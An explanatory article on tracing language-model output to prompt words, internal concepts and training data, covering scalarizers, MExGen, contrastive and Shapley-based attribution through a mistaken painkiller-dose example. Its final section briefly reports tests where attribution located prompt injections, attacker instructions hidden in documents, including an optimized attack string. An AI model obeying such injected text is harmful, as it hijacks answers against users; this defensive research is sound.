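# Multi-level explanations for language models: tracing generated text to the prompt, internal concepts and training data

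## The questions an explanation of generated text can answer

Multi-level explanations trace text written by a language model back to the words of the prompt, the concepts represented inside the model, and the documents it was trained on. The methods come from research communities that long worked separately. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, name three of them: explainable AI, which studies inputs; data-centric AI, which studies training data; and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the insides of the network. Researchers in each field use their own terms for largely the same problem.

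### How a model writes

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again. Now "the" gets 0.77. Repeating this step produces longer texts. This complicates explanation because, after the first step, the model's own output is part of its input, so a late word in an answer may depend on an early one as much as on the prompt.

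Inside the network each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Layer after layer rewrites the vector in the light of the surrounding text. The vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state. At the end the model multiplies the last hidden state, h, with a stored vector W_y for each token y in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a raw score:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

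p(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_v exp(ℓ_v)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits count. If the logit of "8" is 0.5 higher than the logit of "6", then "8" is about 1.65 times as probable as "6", whatever the other tokens score.

The model computes with numbers called weights, which are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The training procedure computes the loss, which is −log p(the token that came next) averaged over the text, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Later stages adjust the same weights to train the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason. Jurafsky and Martin report that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (weights and a smaller set of similar numbers) and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, which is about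 37 tokens per parameter. Each document leaves many tiny shifts in the weights, mixed with the shifts from everything else, so it isn't stored in any one place in the network. Sometimes, though, the trace is strong enough for the model to repeat a passage nearly word for word.

### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a program gives a language model Tylenol's published label for 500 mg acetaminophen (paracetamol) caplets and asks how many an adult may take in 24 hours. The model answers "8". The label sets a limit of 6 caplets, or 3,000 mg, unless a doctor directs otherwise, so the model's answer is 1,000 mg too high. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* describes a similar system, which passes leaflets to GPT-4o, instructs it to answer only from the leaflet, and for some questions asks for just an integer.

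The "8" is an invented error, but a plausible one. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, and the models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the study's rules forbid. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. The researchers attribute this to the model checking the daily total of 4,000 mg but overlooking the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. Their explanation fits the numbers, but confirming it would require an intervention on the prompt or the model.

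Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, hold that a person should be able to put three questions to any output. For the wrong dose they come to this:

1. What in the prompt mattered? The candidates are the lines of the label, the wording of the question and any instructions that came with it.
2. Which ideas inside the model drove the answer? It might be a general notion of the maximum daily dose, or something less relevant, such as the style of package leaflets.
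3. Which training text lies behind it? It might be another manufacturer's leaflet, a health service's web page or a forum post.

The answer to each question is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of a source contributed to the output. The source is the prompt, the model's concepts or the training data, and each part that gets its own score is called a unit. Zhang and colleagues describe all three problems as a search for a function that takes an output and returns a score for every input feature, training example or network component.

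However, a component differs from a concept. Any neuron or layer is a component, whether or not it means anything to a person. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, so that changing it can change the output, and a description of that variable in words. The description can be inaccurate even when the variable does affect the output. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The variable's score may be correct, but a reader who trusts the label will still misunderstand what drove the output.

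### Two senses of "multi-level"

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduced a method called MExGen. Its levels are different sizes of text unit within the prompt, so the explanation covers only the prompt at every level. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the method to questions about a short passage. The researchers first score whole sentences, then score the words in the highest-scoring sentence. On the painkiller label, a first pass might pick out the warning about liver damage and a second pass the figure "4,000 mg" within it.

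In other work, the levels are the sources themselves. Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues built, attributes the same stretch of output to the prompt, concepts and training data. The two senses of "multi-level" can be combined, since training data can be divided into websites, documents or passages, and concepts range from broad ones like sport or politics to a single technique in machine learning. But a tool that uses very fine units in one source can still omit the other two, so the term "multi-level" alone does not identify which kind of tool it is.

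### Why one attribution leaves the others open

The model could have arrived at the number 8 in several ways, including from the label itself. Besides the limit of 6 caplets, Tylenol's label carries a warning that severe liver damage may occur above 4,000 mg in 24 hours, and 4,000 mg divided by 500 mg per caplet is 8. A model that used the warning instead of the dosing instruction would therefore give the wrong number even though the label is correct.

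The number may also come from the training data. NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* gives a maximum of 8 tablets of 500 mg in 24 hours, and so does the leaflet from the British pharmacy chain Boots (2024). A model trained on many such pages may complete an American label for 500 mg tablets with the British number. It may instead have formed a broad association, not traceable to any single page, between acetaminophen and a daily maximum of 4,000 mg. Kousar and colleagues point out that this general maximum does not replace the lower limits of particular products.

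Suppose a developer computes only the prompt attribution and finds that the liver warning scores highest. The score establishes only that the answer depends on the warning, which isn't enough to blame the label. The model may have done the division, or the words "acetaminophen" and "24 hours" in the warning may have cued a memorized phrase. Deleting the warning would make "8" less likely in either case. A concept attribution alone is also ambiguous. If "maximum daily dose" scores highest, either the warning or the memorized phrase could have activated it. Finding the Boots leaflet in the training data proves that the model had seen such text, but not that this answer drew on it. A search might well find the same leaflet if the model had reached 8 by division, because the finished answer would be the same.

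The developer needs to know which of these was the cause, because the repairs differ. If a line in the prompt was misleading, the developer can change how the program presents the label. If an association misfired, the repair is to adjust the model's internals. If the model memorized a foreign limit, it needs different training data, or at least an instruction strong enough to override that limit.

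Experiments on conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge suggest that either can determine the answer, but that the prompt overrides stored knowledge more often than the reverse. In *ClashEval* (2024), when the supplied text was wrong and the model's own prior answer was right, GPT-4o followed the text 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the text was right, each model kept its own wrong answer about 4% of the time. Those models are long superseded, but *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger pull toward the prompt in nine later ones. The researchers gave the models clinical questions and the trial reports needed to answer them, but replaced the real treatment throughout with made-up words, unrelated medicines, household objects or poisons. The models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence. Instructing them to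 be skeptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

One case in that study, where the "treatment" was a toaster, illustrates what a second level can add. The model's internal representations showed its stored knowledge becoming active briefly when the word appeared, then fading as the model processed the rest of the text. Scores on the prompt would have correctly pointed to the trial reports, but they would have missed this brief activation of knowledge that could have prevented the error. For the painkiller, these results are a reason to suspect the label first, but they cannot settle the case because the label contains material for both the right answer and the wrong one.

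### Faithful and plausible, post-hoc and built-in

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. It might write that the label warns against taking more than 4,000 mg a day, which is 8 caplets. This explanation reads well, but the model generates it token by token, just as it generated the answer, and nothing in ordinary training makes it describe the computation that produced "8".

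Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how understandable, coherent and convincing it seems to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Utility is whether it helps someone do what they set out to do, such as deciding when to rely on the model. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because it gives the reader unjustified confidence. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model produced "8" because the label's layout resembles a British leaflet, a faithful explanation will look odd, and many readers would prefer a tidier false one.

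Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers mostly test faithfulness by changing something and watching the output. If the liver warning is removed from the prompt and the model still answers "8" with the same confidence, the explanation that cited the warning is probably unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues turn this test into two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. For example, if an attribution assigns the warning 2.0 points of the logit for "8" and removing the warning lowers that logit by 1.9, the prediction is off by 0.1. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for that kind of change. Otherwise, the model's response to the incomplete label may be due more to the unusual input than to the missing warning.

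Explanation methods also differ in whether the model was trained to support them. A post-hoc method works on a finished model that was not. A built-in explanation relies on structure that the developers added during training, for instance by making the model's output pass through named concepts. Madsen and colleagues favor built-in explanations. They concede that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argue that nothing guarantees it, because standard training rewards good prediction whether or not the hidden states break down into meaningful parts. They have a stake in the argument because they built a model on this principle, but their point about guarantees seems right. Post-hoc methods, however, can be used on more models. MExGen requires only the ability to send a model altered prompts and collect its outputs, while built-in explanations exist only for models whose developers planned for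 them. Even in those models, they cover only the questions they were designed for, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that every part of their model is understandable.

### Who wants such explanations

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know whether to trace a fault to the prompt, an internal concept or the training data. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), from Guide Labs, the organization behind Steerling-8B, gives the example of a model that recites a stranger's private phone number in reply to a harmless prompt. Something in the prompt may have triggered the reply, or the model may be reproducing a memorized document, and each possibility leads to a different fix.

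Internal and external auditors care more about patterns of error than about single errors. An auditor of the leaflet program would want to know whether the same association distorts answers about other medicines, and whether harmful outputs trace back to a group of documents that the developer could have left out of the training data.

The patient who reads "8" needs less from an explanation. A highlighted line on the label is enough to check the answer against. If the question was about dosing and the highlight falls on a liver warning, the patient has reason to look again. A list of internal concepts would probably help this patient very little.

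Rights holders' questions are almost entirely about the training data. Jurafsky and Martin note that much of the text in training sets is under copyright, that American fair-use law may or may not permit its use, and that compensation for its creators remains unresolved. They also note that web data contains phone numbers and email addresses that filters do not always catch, so a person whose number appears in the model's output has a similar claim. A publisher who suspects copying can make a good start by searching for training passages that resemble the output, but one who wants payment for influence also needs evidence that the output would have been different without the text. Guide Labs describes the documents it retrieves as having shaped the model's output, but the scores it attaches to them measure similarity.

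## Choosing the number that stands for the output

Attribution methods alter part of a source, or calculate what a small alteration would do, and record how much the output changes. This requires the output to be a number, but a language model produces text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* introduced the term scalarizer for a function that turns the text into a number. The choice of scalarizer determines what the explanation is about. If the number is the probability of the model's exact words, the attribution scores show which parts of the prompt supported that wording. If it measures similarity of meaning, they show which parts supported the meaning. If it is the gap between "8" and "6", they show why the model preferred the wrong dose to the right one.

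### The probability of the original answer

When a program can read the model's probabilities, a common choice is the mean log probability of the original answer. The program changes the prompt but doesn't let the model write a new answer. Instead it feeds in the old answer and reads off the probability that the model now gives each token:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the changed prompt, ℓ is the number of tokens in the original answer, y_t is the t-th token of that answer, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. In the simplest method, a sentence's score is how much S falls when the program drops that sentence from the prompt.

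Suppose an answer has three tokens with log probabilities of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so the mean is −0.2. Removing one sentence of the prompt changes them to −0.1, −2.6 and −0.3, which lowers the mean by 0.8 to −1.0. The middle token's probability drops from 82% to 7%, and a model generating a new answer from the shortened prompt would probably choose a different token there. In a 30-token answer where nothing else changes, the same drop would lower the mean by only 0.08.

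Using the sum instead of the mean doesn't solve this. The explanation library Captum uses the sum, according to an earlier version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. The sum would fall by 2.4 in both cases, but for any given answer it is the mean times the number of tokens, so it ranks the prompt's sentences in the same order. The problem is that both pool all the tokens. If dropping some other sentence lowers all 30 log probabilities by 0.1, perhaps because that sentence set the tone, the mean falls by 0.1 and that sentence outranks the one that decided the dose.

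Feeding in the old answer also hides some of the prompt's influence. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) shows a model continuing "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" matters when the idiom begins, but for later tokens the model relies more on the part of the idiom it has already written. A low score for "innovate" on the word "box" therefore doesn't mean that the prompt was irrelevant to that word.

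The method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because changing the prompt can push a token from the original output far down the list, and a service that returns only the top few candidates would omit it. The comparison can also vary. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) divides the response's probability with a given prompt token in place by its probability when that position could hold any token, then takes the log.

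### When only the text is available

Many commercial models return only text, so the program must have the model answer each changed prompt and compare the new answer with the original. The MExGen researchers tested five ways to make this comparison. Suppose the original answer is "An adult may take up to 8 caplets in 24 hours" and the new one has "6" in place of "8".

**Embedding similarity** uses a small model to turn each answer into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It takes the least compute of the five. The two answers share their topic and all but one of their words, so their vectors will probably be close together, even though the word that differs is the one thing the patient needs to know.

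**BERTScore** uses a language model to compute a vector for each token based on its context, then matches the tokens of one answer with the most similar tokens of the other. This captures more detail, but the score still stays high when ten words match and one number changes.

**BARTScore** is the mean log probability that an auxiliary language model assigns to the tokens of the original answer when given the new answer as input. It uses the formula above, with the auxiliary model in place of the explained model and the new answer in place of the prompt. The score therefore depends on the auxiliary model's probabilities, which may differ from the explained model's.

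The **summarization model** variant, which the researchers reconstructed from code in the SHAP library, works almost like BARTScore but uses log-odds from a summarizer. Because a summarizer learns to leave out details, its log-odds are a questionable measure when the point of an answer is a detail.

**Entailment log-odds** come from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, which estimates the odds that the new answer follows from the original. This score comes closest to comparing claims, but testing only that direction could miss a change. For example, if an adult may take up to 8 caplets, it follows that an adult may take 6. The researchers computed the score in both directions and combined the results. The score doesn't reflect changes in wording or style that leave the meaning intact.

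All five share a weakness. They miss changes in the model's probabilities that leave the text the same. Suppose the model always writes its most probable token, as in the MExGen experiments, and removing a line from the prompt lowers the probability of "8" from 90% to 55%. The model still writes "8", so every text-only method gives the line a score of zero, even though the log probability falls by 0.49.

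The researchers explained the same outputs with each scalarizer to see how much the choice changed the ranking of the prompt's parts. The table gives the rank correlation between each scalarizer's ranking and the log-probability ranking, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Text-only scalarizer | News summaries (DistilBART) | Question answering (Flan-T5-Large) |
|---|---|---|
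| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Summarization model | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Entailment log-odds | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The text-only methods agree much better with one another. On the news summaries, the correlation is 0.91 between embedding similarity and BERTScore and 0.95 between BARTScore and the summarization model. The second figure is unsurprising, because both methods used the same DistilBART model. More surprisingly, these two methods agree least with DistilBART's log probabilities, even though DistilBART also wrote the summaries being explained. Evidently, the same model gives very different scores when its input is the new summary instead of the article.

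The low correlations may make the methods look more different than they are. For question answering, the cosine similarity between the lists of scores is 0.82 to 0.86. Large scores dominate that measure, so the methods probably give similar scores to the few parts that matter most but rank the rest differently. That is good enough for highlighting one line of a label, but not for ranking all the lines.

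The researchers recommend log probability where it is available, because deleting the text it ranked highest also changed the output a lot by the other measures. BERTScore is their closest substitute among the methods that need only text. This evidence comes from two small models, with 306 million and 770 million parameters, because the interface to their larger models returned only text.

### Why this answer and not another

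The probability of "8" depends on everything that makes a number suitable at that point, including the words "how many" and the instruction to reply with an integer. These would support "6" just as well. A contrastive explanation removes this shared support by comparing the model's choice (the target) with an alternative (the foil).

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this idea to language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to "from", which explains the "-ing" and little else. With "crying" as the foil, the word "dog" stands out. With "walking", it is "stop". For the painkiller, the score of prompt part i would be

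score(i) = [ℓ_8(x) − ℓ_8(x without i)] − [ℓ_6(x) − ℓ_6(x without i)]

where ℓ_8 and ℓ_6 are the logits of the two answers. If removing "how many" lowers both logits by 3.0, its score is zero. If removing the liver warning lowers the logit of "8" by 1.9 and raises that of "6" by 0.2, the warning scores 2.1.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on sentences where a grammar rule identifies the relevant evidence. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Overall, contrastive scores matched such evidence better than ordinary ones. The benefit was smaller when ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% or 64.0% with an ordinary one, depending on the method, and 64.6% or 65.6% with a contrastive one.

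The formula can fail if it uses probabilities instead of logits. Suppose "8" has a probability of 0.90 and "6" of 0.001, and removing a line halves both. The line did nothing to favor "8" over "6", yet it scores almost 0.45. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found this problem when studying which parts of a recording made speech translation models choose a feminine or a masculine word form for the speaker. For English to French, the contrastive maps based on probability differences had a correlation of 0.93 with the non-contrastive ones, so the contrast added almost nothing. They fixed this by using the target's share of the two probabilities, p(target) / (p(target) + p(foil)), which reduced the correlation to 0.33. In the painkiller example, this share doesn't change when both probabilities halve, so the line correctly scores zero. For single tokens, the share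 depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a program that can read logits can avoid the problem by using that difference directly.

Their results also suggest a limit to any explanation based on the input. Hiding the top-scoring 5% of the recording turned feminine forms into masculine ones in over 70% of the cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. The rate for changes from masculine to feminine leveled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine form may be the model's default, in which case there is no cue to hide. If "8" is also a default, learned from British leaflets, no line on the label may strongly favor it over "6".

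Finding a suitable foil is harder in ordinary use. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied errors that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. They looked for the earliest token at which an answer went wrong and a replacement that would correct the answer, and required a logit gap of more than 1 between the two tokens. They found such a pair for only 17% of failures on agent tasks, about 20% in coding and instruction following, and 41% in mathematics.

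For most pairs in the first three areas, scores on the input were enough to suggest what had gone wrong. For example, the 0.6-billion-parameter model used a comma when the prompt forbade commas, and the word "commas" in the prompt had not counted against that choice. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the word clearly counted against the comma. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. One was a wrong digit in 1.0175 to the power of 20, which probably came from the model's arithmetic rather than the prompt. Tan and colleagues propose contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps in future, since some failures build up gradually and have no single wrong token.

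Foils are easier to find when the task supplies them. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses puzzles with one correct and one incorrect option to study models that refine a whole text over many rounds. When the models succeeded, support for the correct option came mainly from the chain of facts leading to it.

A contrast can also compare whole responses. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) replaces as few pieces of the prompt as possible until the new response contradicts the old one. In one case, a Llama model reversed its answer when the question was about conservatism instead of right-wing conservatism. The method needs only text, and a user can replace contradiction with another criterion, such as how helpful the response is. It produces an altered prompt instead of scores, so it shows one change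 that would have been enough to alter the response, but not how much each part of the prompt contributed.

### A word, a claim or the whole answer

Suppose the model replies: "You can take up to 8 caplets in 24 hours. Ask a doctor first if you drink alcohol." Explaining the whole reply mixes two claims that come from different lines of the label. Explaining only the token "8" isolates the dose. For a longer word or phrase, the program has to combine several tokens carefully. For example, the Italian "professore" is also the beginning of the feminine "professoressa", so Conti and colleagues count a word's probability only if the word ends there.

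Log probability suits a particular token or phrase, but a claim can be worded in many ways. If the model switches from "8" to "eight", the log probability of the original text falls even though the claim is the same. Entailment is therefore the better measure for claims.

A program can also choose which output words to explain. PECoRe, a procedure in the Inseq toolkit, compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied context, selects the output tokens that the context affects most, and computes contrastive scores only for those. In one demonstration, Sarti and colleagues gave a model Wikipedia passages and a question about Hawaii. The model answered correctly, but the passages scored low for the answer. The researchers suspected that the model had memorized the answer, so they asked again without the passages, and it was still correct.

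The choice of span matters most when a model reasons at length before answering. Suppose it writes "4,000 ÷ 500 = 8" and then gives "8" as its answer. If the program keeps the reasoning in place and explains only the final token, deleting the liver warning will barely change the score, because the reasoning already contains the result. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, therefore adds up direct contributions and those that pass through intermediate reasoning. The user can select any span to explain, from one answer token to the complete response.

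The target also determines which reasoning steps seem important, as Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Anchors*. They studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. In one test, they interrupted the model after each sentence, made it answer immediately, 100 times over, and measured how the distribution of answers shifted. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect. In another test, they let the model continue freely, 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. The most influential sentences in this test were those that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step, probably because a plan often makes a calculation inevitable, so the model writes the calculation again if it is removed.

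Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, since at 100 continuations per sentence, an average solution would need more than 14,000. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) return to the mean log probability, but compute it separately for each step of the existing text. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one step or prompt sentence at a time and runs the model once over the remaining text to measure the effect on every later step. The scores describe how the steps of this particular text support one another. Finding out whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route still requires sampling.

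## Tracing an output to parts of the prompt

Once a scalarizer is chosen, a program can score the parts of the prompt. Sun sorts the scoring methods into families. Perturbation methods delete or replace a piece of the input and measure the effect. Surrogate methods fit a simple formula to many such measurements, and Shapley methods average a piece's effect over different combinations of the other pieces. All three can work by running the model on altered prompts, but gradient and attention methods need access to the network's internals.

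### MExGen step by step

The 2025 version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* describes MExGen as a four-step loop that cuts the prompt into units, drops some of them, scores the units, and splits the highest-scoring ones.

**Segmentation.** The units are paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. The software library spaCy finds the sentences and words. To find phrases, the program uses spaCy's parse tree, in which each word is attached to the word it depends on. Any branch of up to 10 tokens becomes a phrase, and the program splits longer branches. It then merges fragments that are too small to be useful, such as a preposition separated from its object. Users can exclude text from scoring, and the researchers excluded punctuation, system prompts and, in question answering, the question itself. With those settings, an explanation of the painkiller answer could not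 show whether the wording of the question mattered.

**Perturbation.** The program makes copies of the prompt with one or a few units missing and runs the model on each copy.

**Scoring.** The scalarizer gives a number for each copy, and an attribution algorithm combines these numbers into one score per unit.

**Refinement.** The program rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It splits a unit only if the unit's score is among the k highest and at least a threshold φ. For the small DistilBART model, the researchers set k to 3 and φ to about 1/3, so a sentence had to score in roughly the top third of the range to be split. For larger summarization models, they split the top quarter of the sentences and used no threshold. For question answering, where the passages were short, they split only the top sentence.

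The resulting list mixes words or phrases from the chosen sentences with the other sentences, which stay whole. The program then scores the entire list again.

The rescaling keeps the order of positive and negative scores, which matters for explaining errors. On the painkiller label, the line that sets the limit at 6 caplets probably counts against the answer "8", so its score would be negative and the program would never split it. A developer might still want to know which words in that line had an effect, and MExGen lets the user choose by hand which units to split.

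### Three ways to score the units

The simplest scorer is **leave-one-out**, the fall in the scalarizer S when a single unit is missing:

ξ_s = S(x) − S(x without s)

where x is the full prompt and ξ_s is the score of unit s. A prompt with d units needs d runs, plus one for the original prompt.

**C-LIME** is a constrained version of LIME, a widely used surrogate method from 2016. It drops several units at once and looks for the weights that best predict the result:

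ξ = argmin_w Σ_i π(z_i) · (w · z_i − S(x_i))² + λR(w)

Here x_i is the i-th altered prompt, and z_i is a list with a 1 for each unit still present and a 0 for each missing one. The product w · z_i adds up the weights of the units that are present, and the best-fitting weights are the units' scores. The function π controls how much each altered prompt counts. R penalizes complicated solutions, but the researchers switched it off so that every unit would get a score.

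By default, LIME uses thousands of altered prompts regardless of the text's length, and may remove any number of units, or all of them. C-LIME uses about 10 prompts per unit for small models and 5 for large ones, and removes at most two or three units at once. It also gives the same total weight to each number of removed units, so the unaltered prompt counts as much as all the prompts with one unit removed combined. This weighting keeps the fit close to the prompt the user wrote.

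**L-SHAP** is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the scalarizer when that unit is added to the prompt, taken over every order in which the units could be added to an empty prompt. The values of all units add up to the difference in the scalarizer between the full prompt and the empty one. Computing them exactly takes one run for every possible subset of units, or about 1.1 trillion runs for 40 sentences.

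L-SHAP reduces the work by varying only a unit's neighbors:

ξ_s = 1/(K+1) · Σ_A [S(x without A) − S(x without A and s)] / C(|N_s|, |A|)

N_s contains the units up to M places before or after s. The sum runs over every set A of at most K of these neighbors, including the empty set, and C(|N_s|, |A|) is the number of sets the same size as A. The formula averages the effect of dropping s over all sets A of the same size, then averages those results across sizes. The researchers used K = 2, with M = 2 for small models and M = 1 for large ones. Neighboring units share many of the same altered prompts, so a long text needs about nine runs per unit for small models and four for large ones.

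For large models the researchers used C-LIME and L-SHAP only after refinement. To choose which sentences to split, they relied on leave-one-out alone.

### What refinement saves and what it can miss

For a prompt of 40 sentences with 20 words each, at 5 runs of the model per unit, scoring all 800 words directly takes 4,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 200. If the program then splits three sentences into words, it has 97 units to score (60 words and 37 whole sentences), which takes another 485 runs. The total is 685 runs, about a sixth as many as scoring every word directly.

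The saving grows with the length of the text. With 400 sentences, the direct method needs 40,000 runs and refinement needs 4,285. Nearly all of the refinement runs go to scoring whole sentences twice, so the saving can't exceed a factor of 10 unless the program starts from a coarser level, such as paragraphs.

All of this assumes that an important word makes its sentence score high. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested a similar assumption about sentences and their paragraphs. On questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from more than one document, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. This strongly supports refinement in texts like these, where most of the material is irrelevant to the question.

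It can still fail when parts of a sentence have opposite effects on the scalarizer. Suppose a label contains the sentence "Take 2 caplets every 6 hours, but no more than 6 caplets in 24 hours." The first half suggests 8 caplets a day, which the second half rules out. If the first half adds 1.5 to the scalarizer and the second half subtracts 1.4, dropping the whole sentence changes it by only 0.1. The program would then not split the sentence, and would miss the words that may have caused the error.

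AttriBoT instead refines by discarding the low-scoring paragraphs and scoring sentences within the shortened prompt, so each later run also takes less computation. It can combine this with storing and reusing the model's internal vectors for the text before a dropped sentence. Dropping the sentence doesn't change those vectors, so reusing them saves about half the computation without reducing accuracy. AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one to compute how probable the large model's answer is under each altered prompt. Liu and colleagues report speedups of more than 300 times for leave-one-out, with a closer match to the large model's true leave-one-out scores than earlier methods achieved.

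### Redundant evidence

Leave-one-out has a deeper problem that making it faster doesn't fix: it can miss information that appears more than once. Suppose the liver warning appears twice in the prompt, once from the carton and once from the leaflet, and either copy is enough to produce "8". Dropping both copies lowers the scalarizer by 2.0, but dropping only one doesn't change it. Leave-one-out therefore gives each copy a score of zero, and a developer reading the scores would conclude that the warning had no effect. *MaxShapley* (2025) raises the same objection for search engines that write answers from several web pages, where two sources often provide the same evidence.

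The Shapley value handles this case better. Whichever copy is added first gets the full 2.0 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 1.0. L-SHAP gives the same result if the copies are next to each other, with M = 1 and K = 2. With M = 2 and K = 2, each copy gets only 0.5, because fewer of the sets L-SHAP averages over include the other copy. If the copies are outside each other's neighborhood, L-SHAP never drops them together, so both get zero.

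In the opposite case, pieces of evidence work only in combination. For example, a model needs both numbers to divide 4,000 mg by 500 mg. If the scalarizer falls by 2.0 whether one number is dropped or both, the scores are as follows.

| Method | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| L-SHAP, lines adjacent (M = 1, K = 2) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
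| L-SHAP, lines far apart | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

The Shapley value divides the credit sensibly in both cases, but it gives the same scores in both. A developer who wants to stop the error needs to tell the cases apart, because deleting one line would fix it in the second case and have no effect in the first.

C-LIME sometimes drops two distant sentences together, but it can't test every pair. There are 780 pairs among 40 sentences, so 200 runs with at most two missing sentences cover at most about a quarter of them. MExGen's settings for large models are the most likely to miss interchangeable sentences, because they use leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split. Two such sentences would both score zero, and the program would probably split neither. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which removes unhelpful passages from prompts, found leave-one-out less accurate and less robust than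 Shapley values, but a reasonable choice on a small computing budget.

Scoring combinations as well as single units gives a more complete answer. The interaction between two lines is the effect of dropping both minus the sum of their separate effects. This is 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 for the duplicated warning and 2.0 − 4.0 = −2.0 for the two numbers in the division, so the sign distinguishes the two cases. A long text has too many combinations to measure, but usually only a few matter, and *SPEX* (2025) uses this to search for the important ones without listing them all. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits a collection of small decision trees to the model's responses to altered prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. Its advantage over a linear fit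 grew with the number of altered prompts. Interactions are harder to display than single scores, however, because a program can color a sentence by its score but has no equally simple way to show that three sentences matter only together.

### ContextCite, TextGenSHAP and PartitionSHAP

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also fits a linear formula to altered prompts, but removes far more text than C-LIME. It keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability, so a typical run omits about half the text. It converts the probability p of the original answer to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.

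With LASSO, the program needs fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. This works because each statement depends on only a few sentences. The researchers counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. In news summaries, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences, compared with at most 6 in answers based on Wikipedia articles.

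ContextCite also handles the duplicated warning, because both copies are missing in a quarter of the runs. Without the LASSO penalty, the fit would give each copy a score of 1.0, as the Shapley value does. However, the scores describe how the model behaves with half the prompt missing, which may differ from how it used the complete prompt.

The researchers tested the method on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over a model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of cases. In one exception, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake, into which the researchers had inserted an optimized attack string. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the attack string, so the attribution had found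 the real cause. Cohen-Wang and Shah's group call such attributions contributive, meaning that they identify what caused a statement. A corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the statement. A corroborative method might find no text on the label that supports the wrong dose of 8 caplets.

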